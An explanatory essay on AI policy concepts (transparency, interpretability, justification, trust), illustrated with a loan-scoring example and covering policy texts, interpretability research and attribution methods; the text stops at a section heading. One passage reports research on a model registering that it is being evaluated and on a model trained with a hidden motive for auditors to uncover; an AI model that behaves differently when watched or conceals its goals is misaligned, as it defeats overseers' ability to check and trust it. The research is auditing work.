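# Transparency, interpretability, justification and trust as aims of AI policy

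## What do transparency, interpretability, justification and trust each mean?

Transparency, interpretability, justification and trust are four aims that governments, international bodies and companies set for artificial intelligence (AI), especially for systems that help decide who gets a loan or a university place. Policy texts tend to list them together, and scholars and officials often use one word when they mean another, but they are different kinds of thing. Transparency is an act of disclosure, interpretability is a relation between a model and a person, justification is a set of reasons, and trust is an attitude.

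### A refused loan

Suppose that a lender scores each applicant with this formula:

score = 300 + (4 × income in thousands of euros) − (40 × late payments) + (5 × years at the current address)

The lender approves everyone who scores 400 or more. Ana has an income of 30,000 euros, one late payment on her record and two years at her address. Her score is 300 + 120 − 40 + 10 = 390, so the lender refuses her.

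The formula is a model, a rule that turns facts about a case into an output. The facts are its inputs; Ana's are 30, 1 and 2. The fixed numbers (300, 4, −40 and 5) are its parameters, which are the same for every applicant. Staff may have chosen them by hand, or a computer may have fitted them to records of past loans, which is called "training" the model. Ana's score is 390 either way. The cut-off of 400 is outside the model because it is the lender's choice about how to use the score.

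In most policy texts, transparency means making information about a system, or about those who run it, available to some audience. The claim that a lender "is transparent" is therefore incomplete unless we know which information it discloses and to whom. The lender could tell Ana only that it refused her application. It could also give her the score and the cut-off, the whole formula with the three facts it holds about her, or an account of who chose the parameters and on what evidence. A regulator might receive all of this while Ana receives none of it. Machine learning researchers also use the word in a narrower technical sense, set out by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, in which a model is transparent if a person can understand its mechanism.

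Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or why it gives its outputs, and the term covers several distinct properties. It depends on the person as much as on the model. A statistician may cope with fifty inputs, while Ana would give up at ten. Secrecy does not reduce interpretability. Even if the lender keeps its formula secret, the formula is still simple enough that Ana could work through it with a pencil if she had it.

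Ana received five points for each year at her address, so two more years there would have brought her score to exactly 400 and got her the loan. She may understand this and still ask whether a lender should count a recent move against anyone. To answer her, the lender needs reasons that can't be found by studying the four parameters. It might have records showing that people who moved recently repay less often, and an argument that it is fair to judge Ana by what other movers did. Justification consists of reasons showing that a decision, or the use of a system, was right or permissible by some standard. The standard has to be named, because the same refusal can be lawful but unfair.

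Ana may also ask whether she has reason to count on this lender to keep her payment record accurately, for example, or to apply the same formula to everybody. Trust is the attitude of a person who counts on someone or something without a guarantee. Trustworthiness is a property of the one trusted, which the philosopher Onora O'Neill breaks down into honesty, competence and reliability in the matter at hand. Either can exist without the other, since Ana may trust a lender that falsifies its records or distrust an honest one. Mere reliance means acting on the expectation that something will work, whatever one's attitude to it. If this is the only lender in town, Ana may rely on it for her next application without trusting it.

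An explanation is an account of why an output or decision came about, such as "Your late payment lowered your score by 40 points." A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have changed the result, such as "With an income of 32,500 euros, you would have been approved." The lender can offer either without disclosing its formula. It could even give such explanations for a model too complicated for anyone to follow, by applying a separate method afterwards; these are usually called post-hoc explanations. Explanations can also be wrong. Their faithfulness is the degree to which they match what actually produced the output. A letter attributing Ana's refusal to her age would not be faithful at all, because age is not an input. Even a faithful explanation doesn't establish whether the refusal was right.

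Accountability means having to answer for one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Ana's lender is accountable if a court or a supervisor can demand its reasons and then fine it or order it to reconsider. Publishing the formula on a website does not create a body with these powers. Contestability is narrower. It means that Ana herself can challenge the decision and have it changed if her challenge succeeds.

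### How policy documents combine the words

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard on AI, the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, in 2019. The standard, last revised in May 2024, is not legally binding. Its five principles for AI, usually called the OECD AI Principles, include one headed "Transparency and explainability". This principle asks those who develop or operate AI systems to provide "meaningful information" for four purposes: to give people a general understanding of AI systems, to let them know when they are dealing with one, to help those affected understand an output where "feasible and useful", and to enable those harmed by an output to challenge it. Giving Ana the formula would do much to help her understand the output. The clause on challenges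 comes closest to justification, since people need grounds for a challenge, but the principle does not require the lender to show that its decision was right.

The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* says that transparency "carries multiple meanings" and uses several of them. Transparency covers telling people that AI is in use, and also enabling them to understand how developers build and train a system and how it operates. Explainability means enabling affected people to understand how an outcome "was arrived at". Both terms therefore involve helping people understand AI. The OECD says transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets.

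In the preamble, the OECD calls trust "a key enabler of digital transformation". Later in the same sentence, it names "the trustworthiness of AI systems" as a key factor in the spread of AI. It doesn't acknowledge that trust is an attitude people have, while trustworthiness is a property of the systems. The difference matters because a lender could win more trust with a good advertising campaign without becoming more trustworthy.

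The EU's counterpart is the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which its High-Level Expert Group on AI completed after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines focus on trustworthiness as a property of AI systems. They define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements for it. One of these, transparency, covers traceability (keeping records that let someone reconstruct how a result came about), explanations "adapted to the stakeholder concerned", telling people that they are dealing with a machine, and information about what the system can and cannot do. Accountability is a separate requirement that includes auditing and redress. Someone could justify using a system on the grounds that it is lawful and ethical, but the transparency requirement, as the Commission summarises it, does not include giving that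 justification. In July 2020 the group turned the guidelines into a self-assessment checklist, so the people who build or use a system check for themselves whether it is trustworthy.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates the terms more carefully than either the OECD principle or the Commission's summary. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework, NIST treats transparency, explainability and interpretability as distinct but mutually supporting. Transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability "how" the system reached a decision, and interpretability "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. In Ana's case, what happened is that she scored 390 and the lender refused her, and the weighted sum is how the system reached that result. NIST also warns that a transparent system is "not necessarily"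 accurate or fair, which the other two texts do not spell out.

NIST's wording is weak because "why" is ambiguous. If Ana asks why she was refused, the lender can name a cause (the late payment took off 40 points) or offer a justification (late payers default more often, and a lender may protect itself against that). NIST does not specify which of the two an interpretable system should supply. It does mention justification elsewhere in the chapter, where it says that organisations must often trade one quality against another, such as accuracy against interpretability, and should resolve such conflicts in a way that is "both transparent and appropriately justifiable". But this applies to the design of a system and would not give an applicant like Ana a reason for her own refusal.

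NIST may change these definitions. Its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) now carries a notice that it is being updated. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to delete references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those deletions affects the terms defined here, but NIST has redefined them before. Its draft taxonomy of AI risk (NIST, 2021) classed all three as matters of how people perceive AI systems, and used "transparency" to mean that a system's output was sufficient for evaluating compliance.

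Other institutions do the opposite and use one word to cover the rest. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Transparency and Explainability*, course material from the UK's national institute for data science and AI, transparent AI includes both the interpretability of the system and the quality of a process that people can see is "clearly justified and explained". Under that definition, the lender could publish everything it has and still fall short of transparency if it had no good reason to count years at an address.

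### The assumed chain from disclosure to trust

Much of this wording rests on the assumption that disclosing information about a system helps people understand it, that understanding leads them to accept it, and that acceptance grows into trust and wider use. The OECD comes closest to stating this whole sequence when it says that public discussion and dedicated bodies should foster "understanding of AI systems and increase acceptance and trust". NIST gives a shorter version, in which transparency "increases confidence in the AI system" by promoting understanding.

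Computer scientists reached a similar idea from a practical problem. According to Larsson and Heintz's *Transparency in artificial intelligence* (2020), researchers saw that many AI applications went unused, partly because users did not trust them, and hypothesised that making systems more explainable would help people to understand and "thereby trust" them. Larsson and Heintz add that research on explainable AI has seldom drawn on what social scientists know about explanation.

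They also offer a reason why the chain can seem too obvious to need testing. People habitually describe knowing as seeing, as when they call an argument clear or say that a puzzled person is in the dark. "Transparent" is a metaphor of the same kind, so a transparent system sounds like one that people already understand, and the term also has the positive associations of knowledge. This may help explain the word's popularity. Larsson and Heintz cite a survey of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines in which transparency was the most common principle.

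The Responsible AI Initiative of BAIR, the AI research laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, includes trust and adoption in its definition of transparency. It defines making AI transparent as helping people understand it "well enough to meaningfully use, trust, and adopt" it. Suppose the lender sends Ana its formula, and she works through it, decides that the points for staying put penalise people who move for work, and goes to another lender. The first lender was transparent with her in the ordinary sense, but not by the Berkeley definition, because she understood the formula and chose not to use the lender.

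Each step in the chain is a claim about how people behave, and any of these claims could be false. Ana may never open the letter. She may accept that the lender added up her points correctly and still doubt its honesty. O'Neill's objection to the last step starts from roughly this point. NIST itself labels as an "underlying assumption" the claim that people perceive risk because they cannot make sense of a system's output. Ana could just as well have become alarmed only after she read the formula.

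The chain leaves out justification. None of its steps requires the loan refusal to be right, so a lender with a clear but indefensible formula could satisfy them all, provided its customers were content. And since the last step requires only that customers trust the lender, it would count as a success even if it did not deserve their trust.

### Mix-ups in the scholarly literature

Even scholars who try to clarify these terms can confuse them. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, warn that people use "transparent", "interpretable" and "explainable" interchangeably, and they use Lipton's scheme to distinguish the terms. The published chapter placed explainability at the top of that scheme, with transparency and interpretability beneath it. A later version, with corrections marked as added after publication, states that Lipton's top term is interpretability,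 which divides into transparency and post-hoc explanations. It also states that the definition of explainability the chapter took from the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim was their definition of interpretability. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff attribute both errors to oversight.

A slip like this changes what a sentence means. Ana's lender has an interpretable model in Lipton's sense, since anyone can follow a sum with four parameters. But Kieser and colleagues now say they meant "interpretability" in a narrower sense, which refers mainly to post-hoc explanations, and the lender has not given Ana one.

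Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) argue in *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* that the Act uses the three terms interchangeably and that the ambiguity creates a liability risk large enough to deter investment. Their evidence for this is weak. The article they quote, in the wording of the Commission's 2021 proposal, requires high-risk systems to be "sufficiently transparent to enable users to interpret the system's output", which makes transparency a means to interpretation and does not equate the two. The paper also defines all three terms twice, and the definitions do not match.

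| Text | Transparency | Explainability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, 2021 draft | Output sufficient for evaluating compliance | Operations that people can easily understand | Output that people can use to make a meaningful decision |
| NIST, 2023 | Availability of information about a system and its outputs | A representation of the system's mechanisms | The meaning of the output, given the system's purpose |
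| Kieser and colleagues, as corrected | Disclosure of technical properties | The umbrella term, close to Lipton's "interpretability" | Mainly post-hoc explanation |
| Teodorescu and colleagues, first version | All methods of conveying what results mean, vague ones included | A translation of the link between inputs and outputs, without the details | A cause-and-effect model that people readily understand |
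| Teodorescu and colleagues, second version | Internal mechanisms that people without technical training can access and understand | Understandable reasons for an output | How far experts in the subject can understand the outputs |

What a rule requiring lenders to use "interpretable" models would demand depends on the definition. Under NIST's 2023 definition, Ana's lender would have to tell her what a score of 390 means for her application. Under Kieser and colleagues' corrected usage, the lender could switch to a model that nobody can follow if it added an explanation afterwards. Under Teodorescu and colleagues' first definition, that switch would break the rule.

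## What makes a model interpretable?

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) asks what people want from an interpretable model before asking which models qualify. Researchers usually test a model on records they held back, counting how often its predictions match the true outcomes. Lipton inferred that anyone who sees a good test score and still asks for an interpretation must care about something the score doesn't measure. His example was a hiring model, which should find productive staff while also being ethical and legal. Nobody knows how to write ethics as a function for a computer to maximise, so people ask to understand the model instead.

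Ana's lender could test its formula on past loans in this way. Even if the formula predicted repayment correctly for nine borrowers in ten, the lender wouldn't know whether it would still work in a recession, and Ana wouldn't know whether it was fair to her.

### Five motives

Lipton found five motives for interpretability in the research literature, one of which is trust. He objected that if trust only means confidence that a model will perform well, a high enough test score should be sufficient and interpretability adds nothing. Trust could also mean being comfortable with handing over control, and then it matters which cases the model gets wrong as well as how many.

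Some researchers hope to use interpretable models to discover causes. A simple model may show a strong association between the drug thalidomide and birth defects, which scientists can investigate. But the model learns only the association, and some unobserved factor could be responsible for both.

Others worry about transferability, a model's capacity to keep working when conditions change. Lipton's example is a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It gave a lower risk to patients with asthma, who had died less often because doctors treated them more aggressively. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to treat first, people with asthma could lose the care that had protected them. Testing the model on held-back patient records would not reveal this problem, because those records contain the same pattern.

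A model may also need to provide information to a person who makes the final decision. Lipton compared this to a doctoral student asking an adviser where to submit a paper. If the adviser only names a conference, the student can't combine the answer with what she already knows. A diagnostic model that points to similar past cases gives a doctor more information to use, even if its inner workings remain unclear.

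The last motive is fair and ethical decisions. American courts use predictions of reoffending when they decide whom to release, and accuracy figures give little assurance that those predictions don't discriminate by race. Lipton noted that new EU rules would also let people contest automated decisions. He argued that an explanation is useful for this only if people can show its claims to be false and get the decision changed when they are. "You made one late payment" qualifies, because if Ana can prove that the payment arrived on time, her score rises from 390 to 430 and she gets the loan. Lipton found that little published work on interpretability dealt with contestability. His 2018 version in the magazine *Queue*, also titled *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, omits this passage.

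### Three ways to understand a mechanism

Lipton divided the properties that researchers call interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which concerns what else people can learn from it. He used "transparency" in a narrow technical sense and applied it to the whole model, its parts and the procedure that trained it.

A model is simulatable if a person can work through every step from the inputs and parameters to the output in a reasonable time. Ana's formula takes three multiplications and some addition. Lipton pointed out that a model can be large even if a single case takes little work. A decision tree, which sorts applicants by a series of yes-or-no questions, might ask each person only twelve questions and still have 4,096 possible endpoints. Ana could check her own path through such a tree, but she couldn't take in the whole tree.

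A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. The lender's formula is decomposable because each part has a plain meaning, such as "40 points off for each late payment". It would not be decomposable if the lender replaced income with "factor 3", a number with no obvious meaning that a computer had derived from two hundred bank records, even though Ana could still do the arithmetic.

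Algorithmic transparency concerns training. For linear models, which add up weighted inputs like the lender's model, mathematicians can prove that training will arrive at a single best solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. No such guarantee exists for modern neural networks, which are built from layers of simple units that each combine the outputs of the previous layer. Lipton remarked that human beings have none of the three properties. For example, nobody can reproduce a loan officer's thinking by hand calculation.

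People offer post-hoc interpretations of their decisions: they give reasons afterwards, and the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Researchers have built several machine counterparts. They train a second model to describe the first one's choices in words, draw pictures of what a network has learned, mark the parts of an image that most affect the output, or list the past cases that the model treats as most similar. These methods work on models of any complexity, so researchers can use them without giving up accuracy. Lipton warned that they can yield plausible but misleading accounts, especially if their designers aim to please the audience.

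He called interpretability both important and "slippery" because people want it for several reasons and the term covers several properties, and a model can have one of these properties without the others. A claim that a model is interpretable therefore means little until the speaker says which property it has. For post-hoc methods, he wanted researchers to state an objective and give evidence that their method meets it.

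Researchers still disagree about the vocabulary. Mittelstadt, in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, adopts Lipton's three properties but classes them under interpretability, and reserves "transparency" for questions about how people designed, tested and govern a system. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three positions on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some writers treat interpretability as a precondition for explainability, some treat explainability as a precondition for interpretability, and others use the words interchangeably.

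### A weight that changes sign

Even a model that is easy to simulate and decompose can mislead its reader. In Lipton's example, a model predicts who will catch flu, and its weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs such as old age. Invented figures show how this happens. Suppose a town has 1,000 young people and 1,000 old people, and most of the old people are vaccinated while most of the young are not.

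| Group | Flu cases among the vaccinated | Flu cases among the unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 1 of 100 (1%) | 18 of 900 (2%) |
| Old | 90 of 900 (10%) | 20 of 100 (20%) |
| Everyone | 91 of 1,000 (9.1%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |

Vaccination halves the risk in both age groups. In the town as a whole, though, vaccinated people catch flu more than twice as often, because they are mostly old. If the only input is vaccination, the best-fitting linear model is:

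risk = 3.8% + 5.3 percentage points if vaccinated

Adding age as an input changes it to:

risk = 2.45% + 13.5 points if old − 5.5 points if vaccinated

The weight on vaccination has gone from +5.3 to −5.5, although the people and their illnesses are the same. (The −5.5 is the average of a one-point reduction among the young and a ten-point reduction among the old. A straight sum fits these figures badly, and even gives vaccinated young people a risk below zero.)

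If all we know about someone from this town is that they are vaccinated, 9.1% is the right estimate of their risk, so the first model's positive weight is correct. But it would be a mistake to read that weight as the effect of the vaccine. The same is true of the five points that Ana gets for each year at her address. If a computer fitted that number to past loans, the number may partly reflect the borrowers' ages or whether they owned their homes, and adding either input could shrink it or turn it negative. Ana can know exactly how the formula treats her without knowing whether moving house makes anyone less likely to repay.

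### Are linear models more interpretable than neural networks?

Lipton argued that whether linear models are more interpretable than neural networks depends on which property "interpretable" refers to, although many researchers assume that they are. A linear model with 2,000 inputs requires 2,000 multiplications for each applicant, too many to do by hand. A small neural network with three inputs and four intermediate units has only 21 parameters, and a person could work through it in a few minutes.

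| Model | Can a person simulate it? | Do its parts have plain meanings? | Is its training well understood? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's formula | Yes | Yes | Yes, if a computer fitted it by a standard linear method |
| Linear model with 2,000 heavily processed inputs | No | No | Yes |
| Neural network with three inputs and four intermediate units | Yes, with patience | The inputs only | No |
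| Large language model | No | Mostly not | No |

Lipton claims that linear models are not *strictly* more interpretable than neural networks, and comparing a huge linear model with a tiny network is enough to establish this. But if both take the same inputs, the linear model has fewer parameters and is easier to simulate, and its training is better understood.

Lipton also argued that a linear model often needs heavily engineered inputs to perform as well as a neural network working on raw data, and so loses decomposability. This is only partly convincing. Decomposability, as he defined it, requires a model's parameters and calculations to have intuitive meanings as well as its inputs, and the intermediate units of a neural network generally don't. The argument also assumes that simple models need elaborate inputs to perform as well, which is less often true of records like Ana's than of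 images or sound.

### Rudin's case against black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that for decisions such as parole or medical treatment, people should build interpretable models instead of attaching explanations to models they can't follow. She reasoned that an explanation must be wrong somewhere unless it matches the black box perfectly, in which case it would itself be an interpretable model and make the black box unnecessary.

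Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It draws on more than 130 factors, so if clerks mistype 1% of the entries, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores how serious the current crime is, and a judge who can't see inside it may not realise this. Rudin compared it with a one-sentence rule that predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar error rates.

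A computer found those rules by searching for the list that minimises this quantity:

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

The number λ (lambda) is the penalty for each rule in the list. If it is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to justify adding it. Finding the best list is a hard computational problem, but the algorithm solved it for the Florida data in under a minute.

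Rudin used such cases to argue against the belief that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. She criticised a well-known chart from the Explainable AI programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, which shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The chart has no units on its axes and wasn't based on data. She wrote that complex and simple models often perform about equally well on records with meaningful inputs. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but interpretable models helped her team find mistakes in the data and so improve the predictions.

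COMPAS is weaker evidence for interpretable models than it looks. Rudin herself says that experts designed it without standard machine learning, and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. An interpretable model that beats COMPAS shows that the courts gained nothing from a secret and complicated score, but a powerful learning algorithm might still do better. To argue that it wouldn't, Rudin relies on other studies of reoffending, which found standard and interpretable methods about equally accurate.

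Credit offers a more direct test. In 2018 FICO, the company behind the main US consumer credit score, released data on home-equity credit applications and invited researchers to predict repayment and explain their predictions. *AI Explainability 360* (2021) describes an entry with two rules of three conditions each. It was right 72% of the time, compared with about 74% for the best model of any kind. Across 100,000 applicants, that difference would mean about 2,000 more wrong predictions. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021), which Rudin co-wrote, reports a more complex interpretable model that was no less accurate than a black box. On this data, the loss of accuracy depended on how simple the model had to be.

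Rudin's definition of "interpretable" is also broader than simulatability. It covers any model whose form is constrained to make it useful to people or consistent with what they know about the subject, such as a credit-scoring model that can never raise a score because of another late payment. A broader definition makes it easier to find an interpretable model that matches a black box. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a later survey by Rudin and colleagues, says that interpretable models can do well even on difficult image-recognition benchmarks. Nobody has shown the same for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. In her 2018 paper, Rudin accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, though she had not yet found one.

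### Interpretability as a means

Rudin assumes that interpretability is worth having and asks people to choose interpretable models. In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan disputes that it should be the goal at all. Krishnan argues that the word has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can check whether a technical property such as having few parameters amounts to interpretability. Krishnan also argues that insisting on interpretability mistakes "one possible solution" for the problem, because people usually want it for some further end, such as justification or avoiding discrimination, and may be able to reach that end without interpreting anything.

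Suppose Ana suspects that an opaque model discriminates against women. An auditor could submit pairs of applications that differ only in sex, or compare how often the model rejects men and women who would have repaid. Neither test requires anyone to understand the model's parameters. Understanding them might not answer Ana's question either, since the causes of an output don't necessarily justify it. Pedeferri (2021), summarizing *Against Interpretability*, quotes Krishnan's comparison with a person who is asked the reason for an answer and describes how their neurons are firing.

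Such tests find only the problems someone thought to test for. An auditor who never considered asthma would have passed the pneumonia model, but a doctor who could see that asthma lowered the predicted risk would have been alarmed at once. Krishnan's argument works best when people can state in advance what they fear, and Krishnan says the argument does not make "a decisive case" for abandoning the concept.

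*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability broadly, as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms. It argues that people need interpretability as a safeguard against the unforeseen when they cannot fully write down what they want, a condition it calls incompleteness. Software that sorts mail by postal code doesn't need to be interpretable, because mistakes do little harm, and neither does aircraft collision avoidance, because engineers have tested it thoroughly. Incompleteness differs from uncertainty, which can be measured. A radar operator who is unsure where a missile is can still calculate the margin of error, but nobody can do that for a kind of unfairness they haven't yet thought of.

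Doshi-Velez and Kim propose judging an explanation by how well it serves its task, using three kinds of study that differ in realism. In the most demanding kind, the intended users do their actual job with the explanations. Lawyers might search a lender's files for discriminatory refusals, and the explanations succeed if the lawyers catch more of them than they would without the explanations. A less demanding study gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output for a new applicant or saying what would have to change to reverse it. The least demanding kind uses no people and measures a stand-in, such as the number of rules in the model. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept a stand-in mainly where earlier experiments have shown that it tracks human understanding.

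FICO judged its challenge in roughly the second way. According to *AI Explainability 360*, data scientists saw the explanations but not the model's predictions, which they had to work out. Their accuracy made up 70% of an entry's score and their speed the other 30%. This measures simulatability for experts under time pressure. A separate study would be needed to find out whether an applicant like Ana could use the same explanation to challenge a refusal.

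### Inside large language models

A large language model has billions of parameters, so nobody can simulate it, and few of its parts have an obvious meaning. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover some of that meaning. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* defines the field partly by its demand for causal explanations that experiments could prove wrong.

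Interpretability researchers study a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a text and producing a reply. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, breaks these lists into "features", patterns that each tend to appear with a recognisable topic. Researchers then trace how features affect one another, and they alter a feature to see whether the output changes. They can also add a pattern to the activations to steer the model, for example to make it less likely to agree with whatever a user says.

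Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a more direct approach. The company trains one copy of its model Claude to describe an activation in ordinary prose, often hundreds of words or word fragments long, and another copy to rebuild the activation from that text alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the text scores. When Claude was partway through a rhyming couplet, the text already included "rabbit", the word that would end the second line. On 26% of problems in a popular set of programming tests, the texts suggested that the model had registered it was being evaluated, compared with less than 1% of real conversations.

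Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and asked auditors to find it. They succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the new method and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. The method helped, but auditors using it still failed in at least 85% of attempts on what Anthropic calls a toy problem. The texts can also contain invented details. A good score means that a text carries enough information to rebuild the activation, but some of its statements may still be false. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and seek independent confirmation.

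Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) survey the field in *Understanding AI from the Inside* and find similar limits. A tool may reproduce a model's activations but calculate them differently. A feature with a clear human meaning may not affect the output. Even careful work on small networks has needed correction. In 2023, researchers explained how such networks learn a class of algebra problems. Others called that explanation incomplete in 2024 and proposed another, and a third team showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. Barez and colleagues also report that, in a comparison of automated auditing systems, current tools for examining activations brought no clear gain over testing a model's behaviour. Anthropic's result suggests otherwise, but it comes from a different tool and a single artificial case.

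Some methods study a stand-in for the original model. *Circuit Tracing*, another project from Anthropic, replaces parts of a language model with more interpretable components that approximate them, then maps the steps in this "replacement model". Several interpretability methods can also produce plausible-looking explanations for networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. Writing about a joint effort by five organisations to reproduce and extend the circuit work, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the field to biology because nobody deliberately programmed the mechanisms it studies.

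Suppose Ana's lender used a language model to read applications. Researchers might find a feature that represents her neighbourhood and show that altering it changes the decision, which would be good evidence that the neighbourhood mattered. If they found no such feature, they could not conclude that her neighbourhood had no effect, because current methods explain only a fraction of what a model does. Barez and colleagues recommend reporting that "no deception circuit was found" in the parts examined, and never that none exists.

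### A research goal and a duty on a product

Governments fund interpretability research. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 presents interpretability as a goal not yet achieved and recommends a DARPA-led programme to advance it. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) acknowledges grants from the US National Science Foundation and from a programme on safe and explainable AI at ARPA-H, a federal health research agency. In Britain, Ayonrinde works at the government's AI Security Institute.

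Funders can support research that may take decades or fail, and failure breaks no rule. A legal duty on a product applies as soon as the product is used, so Ana's lender must meet it on the day it refuses her. In 2026, no company could comply with a law that required a full account of how a large language model reached a decision, but Ana's lender would already comply with one that required credit models a person can work through by hand.

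Rudin proposed two rules for the use of black-box models. The stricter one would forbid them for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well, so someone would have to decide whether 72% accuracy counts as equal to 74%. The milder one would let companies use a black box but make them report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. A lender, for example, would have to publish both accuracy figures and defend its choice.

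## Does an explanation of an output show how the output was produced?

A lender that uses a black-box model can still explain individual refusals, because post-hoc methods usually only require running the model on one applicant after another. Lipton warned that such explanations can be plausible but misleading. Some explanations divide a score among the inputs, while others state what would have changed the result. Language models can also offer an explanation by writing out reasoning before they answer. Any of these explanations can be accurate and still leave the applicant with a poor idea of why the lender refused her.

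### Dividing a score among the inputs

An attribution credits each input with a share of one output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a widely used attribution method, which approximates a complicated model with a simple one that only has to be accurate for inputs close to the one being explained.

To explain a black box's refusal of Ana, LIME would make thousands of altered copies of her application, some with a higher income and others with another late payment, and run them all through the lender's model. It would then search for a short weighted sum that reproduces the results, giving more importance to copies that resemble Ana's real application. The search minimises this quantity:

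total over all copies of [closeness to Ana × (black box's output − simple model's output)²] + penalty for a long list of inputs

The explanation is the set of weights in the winning sum, which describe how the model behaves near Ana and may be wrong for other applicants. If the model's behaviour changes sharply even among people similar to Ana, no short sum will fit it well. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough to see which words each had used to judge a book or film review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. Nobody can run the same check on a black box, because the inputs it relied on are unknown.

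Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed another method, SHAP. It uses Shapley values, which game theorists devised to divide a team's winnings among its players. The calculation starts from a comparison applicant and replaces that person's details with Ana's one at a time, noting how much the score changes at each step. It repeats this for every possible order of the inputs and averages the changes. With the lender's formula the order makes no difference, so each input's contribution is simply:

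contribution = parameter × (Ana's value − comparison value)

The order matters when inputs interact. Suppose the lender also took 60 points off anyone with both a late payment and less than three years at their address. If we start with an applicant who has neither problem and add Ana's late payment first, this rule deducts nothing until we also add her two years at the address, so the address is assigned all −60 points. In the opposite order, the late payment is assigned all −60. Averaging the two orders gives each input −30 from this rule.

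Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of sharing out an output satisfies three conditions. The shares must add up to the difference between the starting score and the actual one, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's share must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) reports that some researchers speculated that this method, known as Shapley values, might be the only attribution method that complies with EU data protection law. But the proof doesn't determine whom to compare Ana with.

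### Several true accounts of one refusal

Suppose the lender's average applicant has an income of 36,000 euros, one late payment and four years at the same address, which gives a score of 424. The average *approved* applicant has an income of 38,000 euros, no late payments and six years at the same address, and scores 482. The lender could also pick one approved customer with Ana's income, no late payments and twelve years at the same address, who scores 480.

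| Ana compared with | Income | Late payments | Years at address | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average applicant | −24 | 0 | −10 | −34 |
| The average approved applicant | −32 | −40 | −20 | −92 |
| One long-settled approved customer | 0 | −40 | −50 | −90 |

The main reason for Ana's low score depends on whom the lender compares her with. It is her income if she is compared with the average applicant, and the late payment then contributes nothing. It is the late payment if she is compared with the average approved applicant, and her recent move if she is compared with the long-settled customer. All three calculations are correct, and the lender chooses which explanation to give her. If it doesn't want to discuss how it records payments, it can compare her with the average applicant, which leaves the late payment out of the explanation.

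Merrick and Taly found a milder version of this in a model trained on data from Lending Club, an American loan company. The model would have rejected one high-income borrower, with a predicted risk of 0.28. When they compared the borrower with all applicants, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio contributed nothing to the prediction. When they compared the borrower with accepted applicants, each contributed 0.02 to 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts was the largest factor in both cases (0.10 and 0.11), so the choice of comparison group changed the supporting reasons but not the main one.

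Merrick and Taly propose stating the question first and letting the person who wants the explanation choose the comparison. A student who got a B+ probably wants the essay compared with those that got an A−, rather than with the whole class. Software often uses the average output instead. As *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) points out, there may be no possible case with that output, so the explanation may compare Ana with someone who could not exist.

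The calculation also needs values for the inputs it hasn't yet taken from Ana, and the way it chooses them can hide discrimination. Merrick and Taly invented a removals company whose hiring model recommends every man and no woman. The model ignores lifting ability, but all the good lifters in the company's data are men. One version of SHAP uses values typical of people who share the inputs already set. For a man who lifts well, it gives sex and lifting ability equal shares of 0.05. Another version draws the values from all applicants and gives sex 0.10 and lifting ability zero. Someone who saw only the equal shares would conclude that the company considered lifting ability.

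### What would have changed the result

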